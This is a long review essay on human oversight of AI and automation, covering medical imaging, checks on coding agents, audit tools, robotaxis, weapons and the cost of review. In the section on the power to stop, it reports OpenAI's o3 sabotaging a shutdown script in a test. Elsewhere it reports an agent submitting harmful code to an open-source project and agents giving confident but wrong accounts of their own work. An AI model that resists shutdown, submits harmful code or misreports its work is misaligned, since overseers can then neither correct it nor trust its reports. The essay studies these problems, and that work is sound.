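*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, had nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without an AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Experience seems to offer some protection, though less in the mammogram study than in this one.

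Doctors can also trust an AI too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 radiology study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve average performance because radiologists gave them too little weight. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may therefore lead them to raise more false alarms as well as catch more errors. Teaching them about AI doesn't reliably protect them from bad advice either. In one trial covered by *Augmentation or erosion?*, erroneous advice still misled doctors trained in AI literacy.

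The same review reports trials in which AI clearly helped doctors. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard two human readings, and required 44% less reading. In a trial of 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 55% of patients with AI assistance and 40% without it.

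These trials are consistent with the mammogram experiment, because a doctor who follows an AI too readily will still do well if the AI is usually right. Dratsch and colleagues made the suggestions wrong unusually often to see what happened when the AI erred. The screening trials measured the overall effect on real patients, which matters more when deciding whether to use the system. They did not compare the doctors with an AI working alone, so they can't show how much the doctors' review added.

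### Checking a coding agent's work

Programmers can run the code they are reviewing, which should give them an advantage over someone judging a heart sound. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the compulsory tests in two, and had a "silent defect" in the other two, which broke a requirement but passed the tests. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functionality.

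Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was nearly as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got towards a check that would reveal an agent's error. One task asked for code to total a member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

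| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it by this route | 26 |

Two more participants fixed a defect in other ways. The largest drop is from the number of people who checked something to the number who checked something relevant. In 23 cases people reran an example or asked the agent to "check" its own code without saying what to look for. Nearly everyone did some extra checking, so a company that looked only at activity logs would conclude that its reviewers were conscientious.

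Knowledge of programming helped. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Frequent use of AI agents made no detectable difference. People who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

Participants also improved during the session, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after they had seen how their earlier solutions performed. Their checks became more relevant and they interpreted the results better, though they didn't check more often. One participant said the feedback suggested there "might be a trap in the questions". The 28% is therefore probably a better guide to everyday work, where people have less reason to expect a trap. It is still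 about twice the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked at permission prompts. People may review better when judging the result is their main task, but the experiments differ in too many ways to establish this.

A visible failure may make people more attentive only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the decline could be much smaller than it looks.

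Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% of those in another, so a different selection of tasks could have produced a very different average. Some participants also said they would have checked more carefully if the work had mattered.

### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of scores. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself (*g* = −0.23).

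When people had to choose between fixed options, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). They did slightly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, with the person supplying ideas and the AI filling in routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between their answers.

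The relative skill of the person and the AI had an even larger effect. Combinations did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one set of experiments, in which the AI was equally accurate on both.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
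|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The people who were good at identifying birds could apparently tell when the AI was wrong. Those judging hotel reviews did little better than chance on their own, so they had no good basis for overruling the AI. This weakens the case for human review as a permanent safeguard, because AI systems keep improving and will outperform people at more and more tasks.

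These experiments mostly predate modern chatbots, but the losses also appear with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, and again found that people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better partner (*g* = −0.35). There had been some reason to think the losses were disappearing, because the team's earlier analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out.

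The second figure depends on 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The agents may also have misread some papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of studies point in the same direction.

Results were better in the newer studies when people and AI handled different parts of a task. *AutoAnalysis* can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement, but *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example from automated research. An AI system built models that predict how mutations affect proteins. In one run the system chose its own hypotheses, and in another a scientist with experience of protein modelling selected or rewrote them between rounds. The run with the scientist produced the better model, with a median correlation of 0.551 between predictions and measurements,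 against 0.531, and better results on 134 of 217 sets of measurements. The comparison involved one scientist and one run of each kind, so the difference may be partly due to chance. But the scientist contributed a research direction that the system hadn't found, which is different from checking its answers.

### Feedback and audit tools

Reviewers often don't learn whether they were right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When people received explanations from the AI but no such feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (*g* = 0.30),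 although that estimate is uncertain.

No experiment in the set varied feedback alone, so the difference could have other causes. But people plausibly need to see some outcomes before they can tell a good explanation from a merely persuasive one. The coding participants also improved after seeing their results. If Berger and colleagues are right, many experiments underestimate what reviewers could learn to do. Their finding is less encouraging for jobs in which reviewers learn the right answer years later or never.

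Even a well-trained reviewer may miss the evidence of a mistake in the record of a long task. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original mistake typically occurred about 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the final failure, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A person who reads only the final report will see none of this, and reading the whole record could take longer than doing the work.

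Audit tools are meant to find the evidence reviewers need to catch errors. Queen and colleagues built an AI auditor that can search everything their research system did, answer questions about it and rerun analyses. They planted errors in a paper describing one of the system's projects and gave eight people an hour to find them. The four who had only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The four who also had the auditor and the full record found an average of 3.5.

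That is a very large difference, even for such a small group. However, the researchers were testing their own tool, and only 14 of the 33 problems people reported with its help matched a planted error. The other 19 may have been real faults or false alarms, and a false alarm does harm if it leads someone to change a correct result.

The auditor seems to do much of the detection itself. In a separate test without human reviewers, it had to identify 25 falsified claims among 50. It scored 0.965 with the full record but 0.268 with only the written report, on a scale where 1 means finding every false claim and flagging no true ones. Much of its success therefore depended on having a record it could search. When auditors examined a different agent whose notes were scattered across many files, none noticed that its report had dropped an important warning.

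Human reviewers can also succeed when someone else points out the problem. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent submitted harmful code to an open-source project and a human maintainer refused it, according to a statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that a student had warned the maintainer about the code.

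A reviewer who uses an audit tool still has to judge what it finds. In one session that Queen and colleagues describe, the tool reported a statistical inconsistency in the paper. The participant pointed to a figure that seemed to contradict the claim, and the tool checked again, found that it had confused two quantities, and withdrew the claim.

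## Supervising and taking over: agents, cars and weapons

A reviewer can spend an hour on finished work. A person on the loop, who lets the system run but can stop it, has only until the harm is done. In that time the supervisor has to notice a problem, understand it, decide whether to step in, and act. If *T* is the time between the first visible sign of trouble and the harm, supervision works only if

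*t*(notice) + *t*(understand) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) < *T*.

A better stop button shortens only the last of these. Suppose the coding agent fixing the tax bug starts to delete the wrong database table. The developer might need ten seconds to realise what is happening and one second to press stop. If the deletion takes half a second, the table will be gone before the developer presses stop, even if the button works perfectly.

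### How developers watch their agents

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of coding agents in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Most of these developers barely watched their agents. Those who did look during a run mostly skimmed, or relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as a task taking unusually long.

The developers put more effort into preparation than into monitoring. Some listed files the agent must never delete, and many drafted a plan with the agent or split the job into small pieces. One wrote the hardest part of the code himself when the agent kept getting it wrong. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that the small tasks explain the lack of monitoring, since each run was short and the developer could read the result. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The study can't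 show how people supervise agents that run for hours.

Developers who spotted a mistake during a run often found it hard to correct. One said that redirecting the agent didn't work, so the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. Because stepping in can mean starting over, a developer who is unsure whether something is wrong has a reason to wait. The agent's own account of its work is also unreliable. Another developer estimated that the agent was wrong about its reasons 10% of the time, and said it sounded confident anyway.

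Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping, lasts about 45 seconds. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people needed 16 to 33 seconds to judge a single action with a description in front of them. A supervisor could therefore assess perhaps only one to three actions before a typical turn ended. The longest turns give supervisors more time but require more patience. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

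Users with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. The share of sessions in which users approved everything automatically also rose with experience, from roughly 20% to over 40%. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each action to actively monitoring the work.

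That may be partly right, but interruptions would probably rise even if nobody watched more closely, because developers who turn off approval prompts can no longer object at the prompt and have to interrupt instead. The reasons for interrupting were also fairly ordinary. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections about a third of the time, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time. Some had received enough help. The data don't show how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt, so they can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

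An agent can also stop on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The supervisor then doesn't have to notice the problem, but this only works when the model detects it.

### What a supervisor needs to see

Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, argue that companies give users ways to intervene but not the means to know when they should. A pause button, for example, provides only a way to intervene. They say effective oversight requires knowing what the system can and can't do, observing what it is doing, controlling how it works, and intervening in time.

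Their fieldwork took place in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then combined the averages, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly's speed happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong", and the team discovered the fault only by examining how the agent had reached the answer.

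Reading everything an agent does is rarely practical. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find the two US presidents whose birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

The laboratory had a quicker check for another task, in which the agent classified a fly's leg as planted or swinging. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the researcher plotted the positions of both. If one line didn't rise as the other fell, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This plot can replace a lot of reading, but it catches only some errors. For example, Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, and an agent that mixes them up can attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looks plausible.

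Better displays have helped people work faster more than they have helped them find errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues first saw a participant believe, from reading an agent's log, that the agent had added three items to a restaurant order, when the browser showed two. The researchers then tested three kinds of summary on finished tasks. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

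They built a new display from these lessons and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster (*g* = −0.65), but their accuracy hardly changed (*g* = 0.18), and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error (*g* = 0.85). People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. These estimates are rough with so few participants, but the rise in misplaced confidence is concerning because a confident supervisor has less reason to keep checking.

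### The power to stop

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote in October 2026 that an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down a model in the middle of a task. In *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*, Constantin (2026) reports his argument that companies should treat a model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control, because they can't trace its behaviour to particular training data or weights. Nadella wants the limits on what a model can reach and do to sit outside the model, along with tamper-proof records of its actions that people can read.

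A month earlier, Microsoft had published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its own models, meant to guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The code would require models to accept shutdown, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

Training a model to accept shutdown and building an external shutdown mechanism protect against different failures, because the mechanism should work even if the training hasn't. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 test runs in which the researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. The test was artificial, but a company that relied only on the model's cooperation would have had no other way to stop it.

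An agent also needs a safe state to stop in. If someone halts it halfway through moving customer records between databases, some records may be in both places and some in neither. The company has to decide before the task begins how to undo or complete partial work. Most actions seem to allow this. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions on its public interface were irreversible, although Claude made the classifications and could see little of the customers' wider systems. For irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, requiring approval beforehand is more useful than being able to interrupt the agent.

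### Cars that need a watchful driver

In a car with driver assistance, the software steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. Zhang and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, found that drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to respond to a request or a hazard. At 60 miles per hour, a car covers about 73 metres in that time. Regaining full control can take much longer. In a 2014 simulator study led by Natasha Merat, drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

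Drivers often fail to respond even when they have enough time. When the US road safety regulator closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it had detailed data on 109 crashes. In 59 of them, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds before impact. A quicker handover wouldn't have helped drivers who weren't looking. Inattention also contributed to a fatal crash involving an Uber test car in 2018.

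*Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, calls the plan to turn driver assistance gradually into full self-driving a "false summit". Waymo competes with Tesla, so it has an interest in this argument, but the gradual approach does have a problem. As the software improves, the driver sees fewer mistakes and has less reason to watch, but remains responsible for the rare cases the software can't handle. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes that features such as automatic emergency braking don't already prevent.

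### Cars with no driver

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with those of human-driven passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
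| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

At the human rate, the same mileage would have produced about 58 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, but Waymo had about three. The largest improvement was at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against an expected 404. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against an expected 169. The counts include crashes regardless of fault, such as those in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

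The human benchmark is partly an estimate. It comes from police records, which Waymo adjusts to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For the middle row of the table, Waymo also raises the human rate because police never hear about roughly a third of injury crashes. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%, so the correction accounts for only part of the reduction. Waymo makes no such correction in the other two rows.

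An IIHS study in July 2026 also favoured Waymo, finding 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo lists the IIHS as a research partner, though the institute doesn't sell robotaxis. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, was more sceptical because data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, so the result for a single city may depend on which crashes researchers count.

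These results don't extend to every kind of road. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and the human benchmark excludes freeways. Deaths are also still too rare to compare with confidence. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, and that rate would produce about three deaths over all the miles Waymo has driven.

The benchmark also includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for a city deciding whether robotaxis would reduce injuries, but it overstates the software's advantage over a careful driver. In a 2022 simulation of a small set of fatal crashes, Waymo's researchers compared their system with a model of a sober driver who never looked away. The system avoided 75% of the collisions and the modeled driver avoided 62.5%, a much smaller gap than the one with the benchmark.

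Crash rates also leave out some dangerous behaviour. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars in Austin had repeatedly passed stopped school buses when children might have been crossing.

### The people behind a driverless car

Waymo still employs remote staff to help its cars when they meet a situation they can't resolve, such as a blocked street. The staff can answer a question or suggest a path, but the car's software keeps driving. In early 2026 Waymo told a US senator that about 70 of these staff were on duty at any time, for a fleet of roughly 3,000 cars. With more than 40 cars each, they can't watch every car for hazards. They are in the loop when a car requests help, but nobody is on the loop to supervise an ordinary emergency stop.

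This arrangement avoids the handover problem, because no one has to take the wheel within three seconds. But it works only if the car can wait safely for an answer. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights, and the cars sent so many requests for confirmation that some waited in the road and blocked traffic. Stopping is usually better than crashing, but a stopped car can still do harm, for example by blocking an ambulance.

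Driverless taxis are probably the clearest case in which removing a human operator has improved safety. The evidence compares Waymo's cars with ordinary human drivers, and it shows that software good enough to drive alone can be safer than the people it replaces. It doesn't isolate the effect of removing a supervisor, because it doesn't compare these cars with the same cars carrying someone ready to take over.

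That software also went through a long period of supervised testing. Google began the project in 2009, and the service opened to the public without a driver in suburban Phoenix in 2020. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million driverless miles, and cited its reconstructions of fatal crashes and its collision-avoidance tests as further evidence of safety. California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and offering a public service. It can also withdraw them, as it did from Waymo's rival Cruise in October 2023 after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian. Few companies put a software agent through anything comparable before they stop approving its actions.

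### Human judgement over weapons

US policy doesn't require a person to approve each use of force. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. The department has said that what counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the situation. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate a weapon, without approving each shot.

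The directive also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The weapons must undergo realistic testing. They must stay within the time and area the commander intended or, if they can't, stop or ask for instructions. Some defensive systems are exempt from the senior review, including those that don't target people and that protect ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

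Speed is the main argument for these exemptions, since a ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile. Another argument is that an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, and a drone that needs approval to strike is then useless.

Those who want a person to make the decision argue that the laws of war require judgements machines can't reliably make, such as whether a fighter is surrendering or whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. They also want a person to be answerable for a killing, and many consider it wrong in itself to let a machine decide who dies. Another concern is that two opposing automated systems could escalate a clash before either government understood what had started it.

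In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence battery mistook a British Tornado aircraft for a missile and shot it down, killing both people on board. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. A minute is far longer than a driver usually gets, but the crew had almost no information from outside the system to check it against, so leaving the decision to fire with a human added little protection.

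### The dispute over who sets the limit

In early 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed over whether a supplier could restrict military use of its models. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said current models weren't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to work with the department on making them more reliable.

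Defense officials replied that law and policy already governed these uses, and that a private company shouldn't decide how the military operates. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month.

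The department had a reasonable point that voters can't remove a company's executives. But Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, and the department can rewrite the directive, so a promise to follow law and policy would not have given Anthropic the limit it wanted. Anthropic's technical objection is a separate issue, because if a model isn't reliable enough to choose targets, an official's authority to approve its use doesn't make it more reliable.

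International talks have run into the same disagreement about how much human control to require. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. They gave a group of experts until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. In November 2025, 156 states supported a UN resolution calling on the group to finish that work with a view to negotiations, but five, including the United States and Russia, voted against it. The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a result.

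As of December 2026, no treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons. The experts' working draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This goes further than the American wording by including control, but governments could still disagree about what is appropriate.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments have made firmer commitments about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control the decision to use them. Russia did not join either statement, and neither is a treaty with inspections.

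The statement by Biden and Xi covers only the decision itself, whereas the 2022 pledge also covers the information behind it. The difference matters because a leader could make the final decision personally while relying on an automated assessment that an attack was under way. That leader would be in the loop but might have no more independent evidence than the Patriot crew had.

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five. He had no better sensor, but he considered the likely size of an attack, which the system didn't take into account. One case can't show how often people would make the right call, and another officer might have passed the warning on.

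The argument from speed is weaker here than in missile defence. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine perhaps 15 or less, so a leader has very little time to decide. But a country whose own submarines could survive an attack doesn't have to respond before impact. It can wait until it knows whether the warning was real, which gives its leaders more time than they could gain by deciding faster.

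## The cost of human review and the choice of what to send to a person

Waiting for a person to review a decision makes sense when a wrong one could start a nuclear war. For a bug fix, the wait has little benefit and limits how much AI can speed up the whole job.

### How human steps limit speed

Suppose people keep a share *h* of a job and software does the rest *k* times faster. A job that used to take one day now takes *h* + (1 − *h*)/*k* days, so the speedup is

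1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*).

If people keep a fifth of the work and software does the rest ten times faster than they did, the whole job goes about 3.6 times faster. The speedup never exceeds 5, however fast the software becomes, because the human fifth takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

| Share of work that stays human | Software 10 times faster | Software 100 times faster | Upper limit |
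|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

Once the software is fast, reducing the human share usually helps more than speeding up the software again.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies the same reasoning to GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. An expert needs 404 minutes on average to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review someone else's attempt. GPT-5 produces a draft in about 4.5 minutes, and OpenAI announced that frontier models could do the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. But if an expert reviews every draft, the process can be at most about 3.6 times faster. OpenAI's paper estimated a speedup of only 1.12 to 1.39 times for GPT-5, because experts also have to redo the drafts that fail. A better model would produce fewer failed drafts, but even one that answered instantly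 and perfectly would make the process only 3.7 times faster unless the review got shorter.

The formula describes one job, but a team's reviewers also have to keep up with all the incoming work. If they can handle 20 changes a day and agents produce 25, the backlog grows by five a day, and after 20 working days 100 changes are waiting. The team can accept the delay, read less carefully or stop reviewing some of the work.

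### Measured output and review queues

Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its Team and Enterprise customers ship about 25% more pull requests. These users chose the mode, and developers who run agents all day might both prefer it and produce more code anyway. If auto mode caused the whole difference, approvals and the waits they caused must have taken about a fifth of these users' time, since cutting the time per pull request by a fifth allows 25% more of them. That seems possible for a developer who answers hundreds of prompts, but the figure can't establish it. Pull requests are also only proposed changes, which someone may still have to review.

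AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on GitHub in June 2026, according to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026). The same paper cites data on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams. Between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, the median time in review rose by 441.5%, and merges without review rose by 31.3%. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes an earlier Faros AI study, in which teams with high AI use merged 98% more pull requests but completed only 21% more tasks, so counting pull requests probably exaggerates the gain from AI.

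*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) gives independent evidence from a company that set its developers a "2x" mandate. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. After the mandate, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance. The number of review rounds stayed flat, which suggests the changes were waiting for reviewers rather than going back for repairs. Late in the study, the company started letting AI approve some changes, which shortened the queue, so the true delay was probably longer.

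By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that public projects merged agents' pull requests faster on average than people's, perhaps because the agents' changes were smaller. Some of that speed may also come from skipping review, because *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' changes were less likely to be reviewed, although the gap was narrowing. Less review hasn't clearly led to worse code so far. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agents' changes to popular projects contained signs of security problems no more often than people's changes did.

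Randomised trials could separate the effect of AI from the habits of people who choose it, but they are getting harder to run. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, randomly decides for each task whether a developer may use AI. In its first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI. In a follow-up late that year, nine returning developers took about 18% less time with it. But a growing share of developers say they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. The trial therefore probably loses the people who gain most from AI, and today's agents are much better than the ones it tested.

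Unattended loops save waiting time but cost money to run. A loop that checks a pull request every five minutes runs 288 times a day, whether or not anything has changed. Karpathy's autoresearch needed about 35 experiments for each improvement it found. Automated checking also adds to the cost. Lijo had a stronger model review a cheap model's drafts and compared this with the stronger model working alone. Using both models cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long, and neither setup let an error through.

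### When checking pays

A check pays when the loss it can expect to prevent is greater than the cost of the reviewer's time. If *e* is the chance that the work is wrong, *d* the detection rate, *c* the cost of a missed error in minutes and *t* the length of the review in minutes, the condition is

*e* × *d* × *c* > *t*.

Suppose five in every 1,000 permission prompts are dangerous, a developer spends ten seconds on each prompt, and the developer catches 13.6% of the dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did. The developer would review about 1,470 prompts, or four hours' worth, for each dangerous command stopped. The prompts save time only if the average dangerous command would take more than four hours to put right. Recovering from the deletion of a customer database could easily take longer than that, unlike replacing a deleted scratch file. The threshold is higher if the developer also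 loses time by rejecting harmless commands.

Lijo extends this rule to ask how long a reviewer should keep looking. In the model, a reviewer takes κ minutes on average to find an error that is there, and the chance of having found it after *V* minutes is 1 − exp(−*V*/κ). Finding the error leads to a repair that takes *R* minutes, and missing it costs *c* minutes later. The first minute of checking finds an error with a probability of roughly *e*/κ, and each find saves *c* − *R*. Checking therefore pays only if

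*e* > κ/(*c* − *R*).

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes (κ), repairing it takes ten, and missing it loses ten hours. Checking the AI's work is worthwhile if its error rate is above a threshold of 5/590, or about 0.85%. The best checking time is then κ times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the error rate to the threshold, which is about 12 minutes at an error rate of 10% and less than one minute at 1%.

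In the model, a reviewer who follows this rule stops when the chance of a remaining error has fallen to 0.85%, whatever it was at the start. A better AI therefore makes review faster, but just as many errors get through until the AI is good enough that nobody needs to check it. Making errors easier to find, for instance by attaching sources or tests, reduces both the review time and the number of errors that get through.

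Overestimating an AI's accuracy can waste more time than underestimating it. If a reviewer thinks a fairly unreliable AI is ten times more accurate than it is, the review gets about 12 minutes shorter, but the total loss is 33.5 minutes per draft once the missed errors are counted. A reviewer who is ten times too suspicious loses only about seven minutes. A team also can't assume that its AI is below the threshold. To be 95% confident of an error rate below 0.85%, it would have to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error.

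Lijo assumes a reviewer who never makes a correct draft wrong. That is optimistic, because reviewers in the experiments on finished work often did, so the threshold for real reviewers would be higher.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers. A small Claude model drafted briefs containing nine financial figures from three companies' official filings, and Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of them. A larger Claude model then reviewed the briefs and could look up one figure at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error.

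With the true error rate available, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it nearly always checked either every figure in a draft or none. At a 2% error rate it skipped three in four drafts, and at 10% or above it checked every figure.

In another part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts were wrong. A reviewer told the correct error rate let no errors through. A reviewer told it was 3% looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of its briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the time values in its instructions, it saved 21 minutes per draft but caused losses of 135 minutes per draft. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

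The reviewer failed to fix the error only when it hadn't looked up a figure that would have exposed it. The experiment was small, used one model with the costs written into its instructions, and provides no direct evidence about people. It shows that how much an automated reviewer checks can depend on a number in its prompt, which may have been written months earlier.

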